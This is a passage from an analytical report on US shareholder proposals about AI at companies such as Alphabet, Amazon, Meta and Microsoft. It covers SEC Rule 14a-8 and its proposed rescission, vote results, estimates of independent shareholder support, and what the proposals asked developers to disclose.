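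In February 2025 the SEC's staff made both parts of this test stricter in Staff Legal Bulletin 14M. Under guidance from 2021, the staff had asked whether an issue mattered to society, but they now asked whether it mattered to the particular company. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a climate proposal that an energy company might have to include in its proxy statement and a software company might not.

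This change should do little harm to proposals at frontier developers, which would struggle to argue that the risks of AI are insignificant to them. A developer might have more success with the reasoning in *Trinity Wall Street v. Wal-Mart*, a 2015 case about a shareholder proposal aimed at Walmart's sale of guns. The federal appeals court agreed that the proposal raised significant policy issues but let Walmart exclude it, because choosing what to sell is the essence of a retailer's business. A developer could argue that choosing how to test and release models is the essence of its business. The SEC's staff declined to adopt the court's method, but a developer could still make the argument in court.

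Exclusion for micromanagement is the greater risk for anyone who wants technical information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that, under the bulletin, a company may be able to exclude a proposal that probes "too deeply into matters of a complex nature" for shareholders as a group to judge. The company may also exclude a proposal that seeks intricate detail or imposes a particular method or timetable.

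Two climate proposals from an earlier season show how the staff decided what a company could exclude. One asked a company to report every year on short-, medium- and long-term emissions targets in line with the Paris climate agreement. The staff let the company exclude it because the company would in effect have had to adopt those targets. The other asked for a report on whether and how the company planned to reduce its contribution to climate change. The staff made that company print the proposal because it left the decisions to management.

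Suppose a shareholder asks a developer to report whether and how it tests its models' ability to help make biological weapons. This request closely resembles the climate proposal that survived. If the shareholder asks for the prompts, scoring method and pass rate of every such test within 30 days of each release, the request has the intricate detail, method and deadline that the staff objected to. Yet outsiders need roughly this information to repeat a test. The exclusion therefore most restricts requests for methods information and for the safety information that is easiest to check.

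A company may also be able to exclude a general request, because the rules let it omit a proposal that it has already "substantially implemented". SEC staff have usually asked only whether the company's existing practice meets the proposal's essential objective. A developer that has published a safety framework under California's SB 53 could therefore argue that it has already given shareholders the general report they requested. In a 1970 case about a proposal that Dow Chemical stop making napalm, a federal appeals court similarly worried that companies would be able to exclude almost any proposal as either too specific or too general.

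About 90% of the AI proposals filed since 2024 went to a vote, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026). Under the new bulletin, staff did not always let companies exclude proposals, according to Governance Intelligence's *New 14a-8 guidance is no lock on ‘ordinary business’ requests so far* (2025), which examined about 60 staff decisions from the bulletin's first month. But shareholders know the rules and may keep their requests vague to get them into the proxy statement. If so, the micromanagement exclusion limits what they ask for even when no company uses it.

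### The SEC's staff stop reviewing exclusions

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal normally sent the SEC a no-action request, asking the staff to confirm that they wouldn't recommend enforcement against the company for doing so. The shareholder could reply, and the staff then agreed with the company, disagreed or expressed no view. Only a court can decide whether an exclusion is lawful, so the staff's answer wasn't binding, but companies and shareholders nearly always accepted it.

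On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop reviewing most of these requests for the season running to September 2026, citing a backlog from the government shutdown. A company could still get a letter saying that the staff did not object if it declared that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. The staff did not verify the declaration. A company could claim a reasonable basis even where the staff had rejected the same argument before, according to Mondaq's *SEC Steps Back From The Shareholder Proposal Game*.

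The staff would still respond to a company that called a proposal improper under state law. A month earlier, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had suggested that Delaware law might give shareholders no right to make advisory proposals, and that a company making this argument, supported by a lawyer's opinion, should win. Because nearly all proposals are advisory and most large companies are incorporated in Delaware, the argument could have kept almost all proposals off the ballot. Zepralka and colleagues found that no company had used it by the time they wrote.

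Caroline Crenshaw, an SEC commissioner, said the November decision "hands companies a hall pass to do whatever they want". The Council of Institutional Investors asked the SEC to reverse the decision by the end of the season (*Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

Companies were more cautious than Crenshaw feared. Zepralka and colleagues counted about 191 notices of exclusion in 2026. Companies withdrew 18 and did not ask for a reply to 15, and the other 158 all received a letter of no objection. Although a company that asked could count on getting a letter, companies did not seem to exclude proposals at a much higher rate than before.

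Fear of lawsuits was probably one reason. Shareholders brought six cases over exclusions in 2026, after 50 years with hardly any, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). When New York pension funds sued AT&T for leaving out a proposal on workforce diversity data, the company quickly agreed to include it. Three of the six cases were settled, two ended largely in the companies' favor and one in the shareholder's. A threat to sue is much less convincing from an individual with $2,000 worth of shares, who would spend far more than that on a lawyer.

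On 14 August 2026 the SEC's staff stopped answering no-action requests altogether, even on questions of state law. Companies must still notify the SEC when they exclude a proposal, but they no longer receive a letter in reply. Atkins had already called the old reviews "tedious, and evidently ineffectual", according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Announces Decision To Stop Responding To Rule 14a-8 No Action Requests*.

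### Amazon's and Apple's ballots

Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025, when the staff were still reviewing requests. The staff agreed with the company on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote.

Amazon therefore kept seven of these proposals off its ballot in 2026, one fewer than in 2025. But all its attempts succeeded in 2026, whereas a third had failed the year before. At the 2025 failure rate, two or three of the seven would have reached the ballot. Glass Lewis thinks the lack of review had a significant effect at Amazon. It saw no similar effect at Alphabet, which filed one exclusion notice each year, or at Meta, which filed two in 2025 and none in 2026.

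Apple's February 2026 ballot contained one shareholder proposal, on the company's ties to China, down from four in 2025 and six in 2024. It was the first ballot since 2023 without a proposal on AI, as Grogan-Fenn reported in *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (2026). Tulipshare, a British shareholder group, had filed a proposal asking Apple to evaluate how AI and growing data centre use might affect its long-term energy strategy. Apple told the SEC that the request was micromanagement, and Tulipshare withdrew it.

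Tulipshare's request was fairly general and looks more like the climate proposal that the staff protected than the one they rejected. Under the old process, the staff would probably have ruled on Apple's objection. Without a ruling, Tulipshare would have had to go to court or rely on Apple to change its mind. Grogan-Fenn's view that the SEC's withdrawal contributed to the thin ballot is therefore reasonable.

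Apple was not typical. Zepralka and colleagues estimate that the total number of shareholder proposals fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, while AI proposals rose from 18 to 20. The number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta combined reached double digits for the first time.

### The proposal to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. Its main argument is that it never had the authority to make the rule in its present form. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives the SEC power over how companies solicit proxies, which are shareholders' instructions for someone else to vote their shares. The SEC now says this does not include power over which matters shareholders may put to a vote, because state law decides that. It accepts that the rule is old but says an agency cannot gain a power by having used it for a long time, National Law Review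 reports.

The SEC also gives policy reasons in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026). It says the rule makes it judge questions of state law and has stopped states and companies from developing their own rules. It adds that companies spend more and more on answering proposals, most of which fail.

Supporters of the rule have a good argument that the SEC had the authority to make it. The SEC originally reasoned that a proxy statement misleads shareholders if it leaves out something that managers know another shareholder will raise at the meeting. On this view the rule concerns disclosure, which the SEC plainly has authority to regulate. In 1947 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's power to make the rule, in *SEC v. Transamerica*. A&O Shearman calls the new position startling, because if the rule exceeds the SEC's authority now, it presumably has for decades.

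The SEC's argument is stronger against the parts of the rule it added later. State law contains no $2,000 threshold, and the staff's decisions on the 13 exclusions have grown into something like a federal law of shareholder proposals. These are reasons to cut the rule back to its original form, but the SEC says that no middle course would solve the problems.

Investors also defend the rule by pointing to its results. In January 2026 EIN Presswire's *Statement Commenting on the SEC’s Withdrawal from the No Action Process* credited proposals with spreading corporate codes of conduct and improving how companies manage climate risk. The clearest evidence is in corporate governance. In 2014 fewer than 1% of S&P 500 companies let large, long-term shareholders put their own director candidates on the company's ballot. By 2024, after a wave of shareholder proposals, 85% did. Other investors warned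 the SEC that companies would face more lawsuits without the rule, according to Corso's *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* (2026).

The comment period closed on 20 November 2026, and the SEC had not issued a final rule by early December. All the remaining commissioners are Republican appointees, so Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) expects approval, possibly with small changes, and then perhaps litigation. The existing rule still governs the 2026–27 season, so the hypothetical shareholder at Alphabet has at least one more chance.

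### What would replace it

Without Rule 14a-8, a shareholder's right to make a proposal would depend on the law of the state where the company is incorporated and on the company's governing documents. Delaware's law allows "any other proper business" at an annual meeting but doesn't define it. Atkins cites the lack of a definition as a reason to doubt that shareholders have any inherent right to make advisory proposals. His critics point to another section of the law, which gives shareholders any powers incidental to those it expressly grants, such as electing directors. Delaware's Supreme Court has not yet settled the question.

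Shareholders could try to secure the right through the company's bylaws, which Delaware lets them amend without the board's consent. The state's Supreme Court has held that shareholders may use bylaws to regulate how a company makes decisions but not to make business decisions for it. A bylaw giving small shareholders space on the ballot would therefore probably be valid, but one ordering a developer to publish its safety tests probably wouldn't be.

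Passing such a bylaw would be expensive because, without the rule, a company would not have to print it, and supporters would have to send out their own proxy materials and collect votes themselves. The SEC has proposed to make this harder too. At present, if supporters send their materials to enough shareholders to carry a proposal, the company can't use its general authority over the proxies it has collected to vote against it. The SEC's amendment would let the company do so, except on behalf of shareholders who tick a box to forbid it.

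Texas already lets companies set much stricter thresholds than the federal ones. Under Senate Bill 1057, passed in 2025, a listed company with its head office in Texas or a listing on a Texas exchange may accept proposals only from shareholders who have held $1 million worth of its voting shares, or 3% of them, for at least six months. Those shareholders must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. The $1 million threshold is 500 times the smallest holding that qualifies under the federal rule. The law could matter for AI because SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas company.

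While Rule 14a-8 is in force, it is unclear whether a company can use a stricter threshold to keep a proposal out of its proxy statement. Atkins has said companies may set their own procedural standards. In *Transamerica*, however, the court made a company print proposals even though one of its bylaws effectively let management decide which ones went to a vote. Rescinding the rule would remove this obstacle to stricter thresholds. Investor advocates fear that Delaware, Texas and other states would then start a "race to the bottom", according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*.

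Some shareholders have asked companies to promise to keep the present system whatever the SEC does. NLPC filed such proposals at Microsoft, Procter & Gamble and Oracle. Procter & Gamble's board recommended a vote against, partly because the SEC had not yet proposed any change. Microsoft settled, agreeing to keep the existing ownership thresholds through 2027, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

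Paul Chesser, the NLPC director who made the agreement, hopes other companies will copy it. The promise is modest, since it lasts only one year and Microsoft's description mentions only eligibility. A shareholder with $2,000 of Microsoft shares can still file a proposal in 2027, but the company may still be able to exclude it on the grounds that it concerns ordinary business.

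## How much support shareholder proposals on AI have received

Support for shareholder proposals on AI has ranged from 43.3% of the votes at Netflix in 2024 to 0.001% at Amazon in 2026. The table below gives the main results. Each percentage is the votes in favour divided by the total votes for and against.

The Apple and Netflix figures come from *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*, a review of 23 AI proposals by Cavé, Hearon and O’Brien (2024). Microsoft (2025) published its December 2025 results, and PRI, a UN-backed investor network, records the previous year's vote on its page *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*. Alphabet's 2026 vote counts come from the company's filing, as reported in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Most of the other figures for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are from the proxy adviser Glass Lewis.

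| Year | Company | Request | Filer | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Amazon | Report on the human rights risks of facial recognition | Harrington Investments | about 28% |
| 2023 | Microsoft | Report on AI-generated misinformation | Arjuna Capital | about 21% |
| 2024 | Apple | Report on use of AI and ethical guidelines | AFL-CIO (US trade unions) | 37.5% |
| 2024 | Netflix | Report on use of AI and ethical guidelines | AFL-CIO | 43.3% |
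| 2024 (Dec.) | Microsoft | Report on risks of misusing outside data to build AI | NLPC | 36.2% |
| 2025 | Amazon | Report on data centres and climate goals | Amazon Employees for Climate Justice | 20.1% |
| 2025 | Alphabet | Report on risks of misusing outside data | NLPC | 12.4% |
| 2025 | Meta | Report on risks of misusing outside data | NLPC | 9.9% |
| 2025 (Dec.) | Microsoft | Report on risks of misusing outside data | NLPC | 13.4% |
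| 2025 (Dec.) | Microsoft | Report on whether its checks prevent customers' human rights abuses | 60 shareholders | 26.3% |
| 2025 (Dec.) | Microsoft | Report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records | An individual | 27.5% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | Report on risks of misusing outside data | NLPC | 12.3% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% |
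| 2026 | Alphabet | Report on climate goals and data centres | Trillium | 7.4% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | Put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | SHARE (Canadian nonprofit) | 3.7% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | Report on water use and AI | Inspire Investing | 1.5% |
| 2026 | Meta | Report on risks of misusing outside data | NLPC | 10.2% |
| 2026 | Amazon | Report on data centres and climate goals | Climate campaigners | 18.4% |
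| 2026 | Amazon | Create a workers' advisory council on AI | A shareholder at the meeting | 0.001% |
| 2026 | Shopify | Commit to respecting human rights when using AI | SHARE | 13.9% |

Every proposal in the table failed. In 2026, IBM's shareholders also rejected a proposal for information on how the company removes bias from its AI models and whether doing so makes them less accurate. Steve Milloy presented it, according to MarketBeat. Walmart's shareholders rejected a proposal that year on how AI and automation would affect its workforce.

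Any list of votes leaves out proposals that never reached a ballot, and some of these would probably have done well. The AFL-CIO withdrew its 2024 proposals at Comcast and Disney after the companies promised to disclose more, and its similar proposals at Apple and Netflix received two of the highest levels of support on record for AI proposals. Amazon kept seven proposals off its 2026 ballot, including one on responsible AI, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026). The SOC Investment Group, a union coalition, urged shareholders to vote against the directors it blamed, but each still won at least 90% of the vote.

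### The trend at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell steeply, according to Glass Lewis. Support for social and environmental proposals across the whole market hardly changed over the same period, according to *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, 2026). The summary's seasons run from July to June, so its 2026 figure covers meetings from July 2025 to June 2026.

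| Average support | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | 21.4% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| All social proposals | 10.2% | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| All environmental proposals | 13.4% | 11.7% | 11.2% |

By these figures, support for AI proposals fell from twice the average for social proposals to somewhat below it in two years. Some of that fall is real, but the figures at both the start and the end of the period make it look larger than it was.

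The 2024 average looks too high compared with the individual results. Cavé and colleagues found only three AI proposals that won more than 20% that year, at Apple, Netflix and Warner Bros., and put the best results at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta between 10% and 20%. Glass Lewis also counts proposals that are only indirectly about AI, so it may have included some popular ones that Cavé and colleagues left out.

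The 2026 average is low partly because it includes a proposal for a workers' council at Amazon, which received 0.001% support. Without this proposal, the average would be about 8.5%. The printed ballot listed by Boardroom Alpha (2026) had four shareholder proposals, but Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) describes five, including the council. A shareholder evidently raised it at the meeting, after nearly all the other shareholders had sent in their votes. Most investors therefore had no opportunity to vote for it, though Glass Lewis cites the result as a sign that investors are reluctant to override boards.

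Votes on the same request at the same company are safer to compare. At Alphabet, a proposal for a human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising got 18.6% in 2024, according to the vote counts filed by Alphabet (2024). A proposal on the same subject got about 14% in 2025, according to the counts in TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board*. Support for NLPC's proposal at Microsoft fell much further, from 36.2% in December 2024 to 13.4% in December 2025.

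Support for AI proposals fell sharply after 2024, but the decline nearly stopped in 2026. NLPC's proposal got almost the same support as in 2025 at both Alphabet and Meta, and the data centre proposal at Amazon lost less than two points. Westcott found that proposals about data centres and climate goals at the three companies averaged 10.9% in 2026, slightly more than the year before. Support for a similar request about water at Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centres, rose from 10.4% to 22.5%. The average for AI proposals still fell in 2026, mostly because of new proposals that few shareholders supported.

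Comparing raw vote percentages with the rest of the market also understates support for AI proposals. Founders control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta but not at most other companies, so the same proposal will usually get a lower percentage at those two. Correcting for this requires estimating how the other shareholders voted.

### Independent support and how to compute it

Independent support is the share of votes in favour, excluding those of founders and other insiders. Companies with dual-class shares, where some shares carry more votes than others, rarely publish results for each class, so outsiders have to estimate independent support, usually by assuming that insiders cast all their votes as the board recommended. If F is the number of votes for a proposal, A the number against and V the insiders' votes, independent support is F ÷ (F + A − V).

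A 2026 shareholder proposal at Alphabet for one vote per share got 31.2% support, with 3,847 million votes for and 8,503 million against, but the percentage depends heavily on the method used to calculate it.

Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Larry Page held 389.1 million shares with ten votes each, and Sergey Brin held 358.9 million of them plus a few ordinary shares. Together they had 7,480 million of the 14,181 million possible votes, or 52.7%, very close to Glass Lewis' figure. All the ten-vote shares, including those of other holders, carried 8,358 million votes.

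| Method | Calculation | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the result by the non-founders' share of all possible votes | 31.2 ÷ 47.3 | 66% |
| Remove the founders' votes from those cast | 3,847 ÷ (12,350 − 7,480) | 79% |
| Remove every ten-vote share from the votes cast | 3,847 ÷ (12,350 − 8,358) | 96% |

The 66% estimate is too low because it assumes that everyone voted. Many ordinary shareholders did not, so the founders held 52.7% of the possible votes but cast about 61% of the votes for and against. Adjusting for the meeting's official turnout of 91.3% raises the estimate to 74%. This is still too low because the official turnout includes 580 million broker non-votes, which are shares that brokers could vote only on the choice of auditor because the owners had given no instructions. Excluding them raises the estimate to 79%.

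The 96% estimate in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* is for a slightly different measure, support among ordinary shares, which have one vote each. It assumes that all holders of ten-vote shares voted against the proposal, including non-founders, who together had 878 million votes. The non-founders may have done so, since they would lose their extra votes if the proposal took effect. But if they had all voted for it, support among ordinary shares would be only about three-quarters.

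The 79% estimate is the best of the three because it removes only the founders' votes, which requires the fewest guesses. But it treats some insiders as independent, such as the director John Doerr, who held 22 million ten-vote shares. It also assumes, fairly safely, that the founders voted against a proposal to take away their own control.

The same method gives a very different result for AI. NLPC's proposal on outside data at Alphabet got 1,511 million votes for and 10,807 million against. Removing the founders' votes raises its support from 12.3% to about 31%, and even removing all of Alphabet's ten-vote shares raises it to only 37.6%. *Meta AGM Results* does the same calculation for Meta, subtracting Mark Zuckerberg's 3,419 million votes from those against, which raises support from 10.2% to 32.9%.

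Founder control alone did not defeat these proposals. Independent shareholders at Alphabet backed equal voting rights by nearly four to one, but more than two-thirds of them opposed the report on AI data. At Meta, 85% of independent shareholders supported equal voting rights, but only a third supported the report. Other AI proposals did worse. By the same calculation, about 24% of Alphabet's independent votes were for the report on misinformation, and just under 10% were for putting AI oversight in the audit committee's charter. At Meta, a proposal on data protection and AI chatbots got 21%.

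Shopify, the Canadian e-commerce company, also gives its founder extra votes. SHARE estimated that 26.7% of independent shareholders supported its proposal there, nearly twice the official result, according to BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026). Such estimates depend on which votes the filer excludes, and filers have an interest in a high figure.

Most of this guesswork would be unnecessary if companies published the vote results for each class of shares. A proposal asking Meta to do this got 20.1% of the vote in 2026, or about 65% of independent votes. In July 2026 Sean Casten, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill that would require it of every company with more than one class of voting stock.

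### Why support fell

Some of the fall in support comes from comparing different companies. Apple (37.5%) and Netflix (43.3%) have no controlling founder, and most AI proposals that reached a vote in 2025 and 2026 were at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. The gap between Netflix's 43.3% and Alphabet's 12.3% mostly reflects the votes of Alphabet's founders. The highest independent support in 2026 was 31% at Alphabet and 33% at Meta, not far below Apple's result. But the difference in companies can't explain the decline that Glass Lewis found, because its average covers the same three companies each year.

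More prescriptive proposals usually get fewer votes. At Amazon's 2019 meeting, about 28% supported a report on the risks of facial recognition, while about 2% supported a ban on selling it to governments. The highest vote on record went to the AFL-CIO's proposal at Netflix, which was very general. Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders* (2024) reports that the board complained the proposal did not define AI or say which parts of the business the report should cover. Proposals that would change how a board works, such as SHARE's at Alphabet, get much less support.

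Prescriptive proposals therefore help explain the low average in 2026, but not the fall at Microsoft. In both years NLPC asked for an annual report, at reasonable cost and without confidential information, on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly. PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* shows that the wording hardly changed. Support still fell by almost two-thirds. Westcott also found that filers generally made social and environmental proposals less prescriptive in 2026.

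The filers' politics also affect support. Conservative groups that oppose companies' social and environmental policies have become more active, and most investors reject their proposals. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that these groups' proposals averaged 5% support across the market, and their social proposals at technology companies averaged 2%. Some of their AI proposals are really about political bias. In 2025, a request for Microsoft to report on censorship by generative AI got 0.7%, and a proposal at Alphabet on discrimination in generative AI got about 0.5%.

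Proposals like these lower the average, but investors don't reject everything that a conservative group files. NLPC's request for a report on data received more support than any other AI proposal at Alphabet in 2026, including those from Vancity and SHARE. At Microsoft, the request did very well in 2024 but badly in 2025. NLPC's politics had not changed between the two votes, although more investors may have become aware of them.

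A change in proxy advisers' recommendations fits the timing better. ISS supported 43% of social and environmental proposals in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 13% in 2026, according to Westcott. Like support for AI proposals, ISS's support fell steeply after 2024 and then roughly levelled off. Cavé and colleagues found that, before the drop, Glass Lewis backed 17 of the 20 AI proposals that went to a vote in 2023 and the first half of 2024, and ISS backed six of the seven for which they knew its recommendation.

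Votes within 2026 also match ISS's recommendations. NLPC's proposals at Alphabet and Meta, which ISS supported, got more votes than the Alphabet proposals on misinformation and on the audit committee, which it opposed. Across the market, according to Cooley, social proposals averaged 34% with ISS's support and 10% without it. The fall at Microsoft was about as large as that gap, so a changed recommendation could explain it, although other things could too.

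Cooley warns that this is only a correlation. Average support for all social proposals rose slightly in 2025, whereas it should have collapsed if investors simply followed ISS. Support may have risen because filers had become more selective, as the number of social proposals that reached a vote fell from 291 to 154. Investors and ISS may also judge proposals by similar standards, so large investors that have become more sceptical of a request may vote against it whatever ISS recommends.

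A retreat by large asset managers could also explain the timing. Westcott attributes the decline in filings partly to waning interest from institutional investors and to political pressure against social and environmental investing. At Alphabet, BlackRock's latest reported holding gave it 321 million votes, equal to almost 7% of the independent votes (those not held by the founders) on NLPC's 2026 proposal. If BlackRock switched sides, independent support would move by nearly seven points.

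Support was already falling before 2024. Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023) reported that support for nearly every repeated proposal at the largest technology companies had slipped that year. Open MIC, which helps investors file such proposals, blamed political pressure and suspected that companies were privately lobbying investors to abstain. It had no direct evidence of the lobbying, only unusually high numbers of abstentions on a few proposals. Abstentions aren't counted in the percentages in the table above, but they lower the percentage when the investor would otherwise have voted in favour.

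Companies also argue that they already disclose enough, and proxy advisers sometimes agree. ISS and Glass Lewis opposed the 2023 proposal on misinformation at Microsoft because they thought the company already disclosed a good deal, but the proposal still got about 21% of the vote. Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance in October 2025 and cited it when opposing SHARE's proposal on AI oversight. That may have lost the proposal some votes. But support for NLPC's request at Alphabet and Meta did not keep falling between 2025 and 2026, which suggests that better disclosure was not the main cause of the decline, unless neither company disclosed anything new that satisfied investors.

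The most likely explanation for the fall in support after 2024 is that large investors and their advisers became less willing to back such requests at the same time. It is hard to tell from vote totals how much each group influenced the other. Prescriptive and political proposals then lowered the average further, especially in 2026, but they did not make investors much less willing to support the requests they already liked.

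### Votes on how customers use the technology

Some of the proposals that received higher support in 2025 and 2026 were about how customers use a company's technology, and these belong in a separate category. A report on whether an army used a cloud service for surveillance may reveal something about the seller's safeguards, but it need not cover how a model was trained or tested.

At Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, 26.3% of votes supported a report on whether the company's human rights checks prevent customers from misusing its AI and cloud services, and 27.5% supported a report on its data centres in countries such as Saudi Arabia. According to GeekWire, the filer of the data centre proposal wanted Microsoft to assess the risk of state surveillance there. NLPC's proposal on AI data got half as much support at the same meeting.

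The investors behind the request about human rights checks could point to a specific failure in Microsoft's own checks. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports that Microsoft at first found no misuse of its technology by the Israeli military. After journalists reported otherwise, a second review found that the military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Glass Lewis similarly thinks investors won't override a board on AI governance unless the filer has identified a clear problem.

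The subject alone isn't enough to win votes. At Meta in 2026, a proposal on human rights checks got 4.2%, or about 14% of independent votes. One at Alphabet on human rights in conflict zones got about 4.5% in 2025, before adjusting for the founders' votes. Microsoft has no founder with a majority of the votes, so its results look less exceptional when compared with independent support at other companies. Its 26% is lower than the estimated 31% at Alphabet and 33% at Meta for proposals on AI data.

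Filers report a much higher figure at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and immigration agencies. Susan Francois of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, which filed the proposal, said that 56% of non-insider investors had voted for a human rights impact assessment that the board opposed. This is the filers' own estimate, and such estimates depend heavily on the method. At Alphabet, independent support for the same proposal varied by 30 points depending on which votes the calculation excluded, and a much smaller error would turn Palantir's 56% into a minority.

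Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on the company's human rights checks on 8 December 2026. The proposal, published by IPJC (2026), asks for a report on how well those checks identify and address misuse of Microsoft's AI and cloud products that violates human rights or the laws of war. The lead filer, a Catholic congregation, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, is supported by 55 other shareholders. Together they own more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's filers. The proposal needs almost four percentage points more than the 2025 proposal received to reach 30% of the vote, the level above which Glass Lewis expects a board to respond.

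## What the proposals asked for and what companies published afterwards

The best-known AI proposals asked for policies, risk assessments or a change to a board committee's duties. None asked a developer to publish its tests for dangerous capabilities or a record of its safety incidents. Even if every proposal had passed and the boards had complied, the public would have learned little about how developers train and test frontier models.

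### The wording of the proposals

In 2024 the AFL-CIO asked Apple for a "transparency report" on its use of AI in its business operations and for any ethical guidelines it had adopted, according to correspondence published by the SEC (2024). Its Netflix proposal also asked the company to explain the board's role in overseeing AI, according to PRI's *AI Transparency Report at NETFLIX, INC*. The supporting statement mentioned biased hiring, layoffs, deepfakes and training on performers' work without their consent, but the request covered only the company's own use of AI. A company that bought all its AI from suppliers could have answered it without knowing how the models were trained or tested.

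The investment firm Arjuna Capital led three proposals on misinformation, at Microsoft in 2023 and at Meta and Alphabet in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The Microsoft text, in PRI's *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*, asked for a yearly report on the risks that AI-generated falsehoods posed to the company and to "public welfare". The report was also to cover any remedies Microsoft planned and "the effectiveness of such efforts". The Alphabet text, in PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*, is almost the same. To report properly on effectiveness, a company would have to disclose how often its safeguards fail, which is safety information, although about only one kind of harm.

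Alphabet's shareholders voted on a different request in 2026. PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation* shows that the proposal asked the board to hire an outside assessor to look for further ways to reduce false information, and to publish a summary.

NLPC's proposals on outside data came closest to asking for methods information, but a company could answer them without naming any source of its training text. According to PRI, they asked about the risks of using such data improperly, what the company does to reduce those risks, and how it measures the success of those efforts.

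SHARE's 2026 proposal at Alphabet asked for the audit committee to oversee AI risks to human rights and discuss important matters with the full board, according to the text in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Directors might have learned more as a result, but the proposal did not ask Alphabet to publish anything, so shareholders would have seen only a revised charter.

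| Proposal | What the company would have published | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Netflix, 2024 | Uses of AI and ethical guidelines | Mostly neither safety nor methods |
| Microsoft, 2023; Meta and Alphabet, 2024 | Misinformation risks, remedies and their effectiveness | Some safety information |
| Alphabet, 2026 (misinformation) | Summary of an outside assessment of further remedies | Some safety information |
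| Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta (outside data) | Risks of misusing data, and controls on its use | Some methods information |
| Alphabet, 2026 (audit committee) | A revised committee charter | Neither |

A wider search found no more direct request. The 23 proposals that Cavé and colleagues reviewed were about AI use, human rights, misinformation, the workforce, algorithms and board oversight. Glass Lewis describes no proposal on dangerous capabilities at Alphabet, Amazon or Meta in 2026. According to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), the four proposals on Microsoft's ballot for 8 December 2026 concern climate, human rights checks, data operations in conflict regions and separating the roles of chairman and chief executive. A company may have excluded or settled a direct request, but none seems to have reached a vote at a major developer.

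In their supporting statement, the filers of the 2024 Alphabet proposal accused the company of ignoring "existential threats" from AI, but they asked for a report on misinformation. Outsiders can test a public chatbot for falsehoods without the developer's help. The 2026 filers at Alphabet could already cite a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information, that Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. Outsiders can't run the same kind of check on an unreleased model or an unreported incident, so they would have had more to gain from a proposal on those subjects.

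The filers' priorities probably explain part of the gap. Unions worry about jobs, and religious investors have long worked on human rights. Among frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also had no public shareholders before 2026, so investors could file proposals at only a few large companies.

### How a losing vote can have an effect

Directors need shareholders' votes to keep their seats, so a large minority vote for a proposal is a warning to them even if the proposal fails. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis adds to the pressure when support exceeds 30%, and ISS does so when a proposal wins a majority. According to Board Agenda, a UK board must discuss a proposal with shareholders if the board opposed it and 20% or more voted for it. No AI proposal had come to a vote in the UK by September 2024. The campaign group Open MIC thinks that support as low as 10% often gets a company's leadership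 to act, but it gives no data and has an interest in believing this.

Who supports a proposal can matter as much as how many do. ESG Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors* reports that Norges Bank Investment Management and Legal & General Investment Management, both among Apple's ten largest shareholders, voted for the AFL-CIO's proposal. Vanguard, BlackRock and Berkshire Hathaway together held about a fifth of the company and probably voted against. If so, at least 47% of the other votes were in favour.

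Of the main AI proposals, only those at Netflix and Apple and NLPC's 2024 proposal at Microsoft passed the 30% mark. NLPC filed again at Microsoft the next year. According to its new supporting statement on PRI, Microsoft still had no public metrics for judging its work on data ethics and disclosed little about what user data it or its partners kept for training. A filer has reason to stress what is missing, but the 36% vote in 2024 evidently did not get NLPC the measurements it had requested. Support then fell to 13%, which gave the board less reason to provide them.

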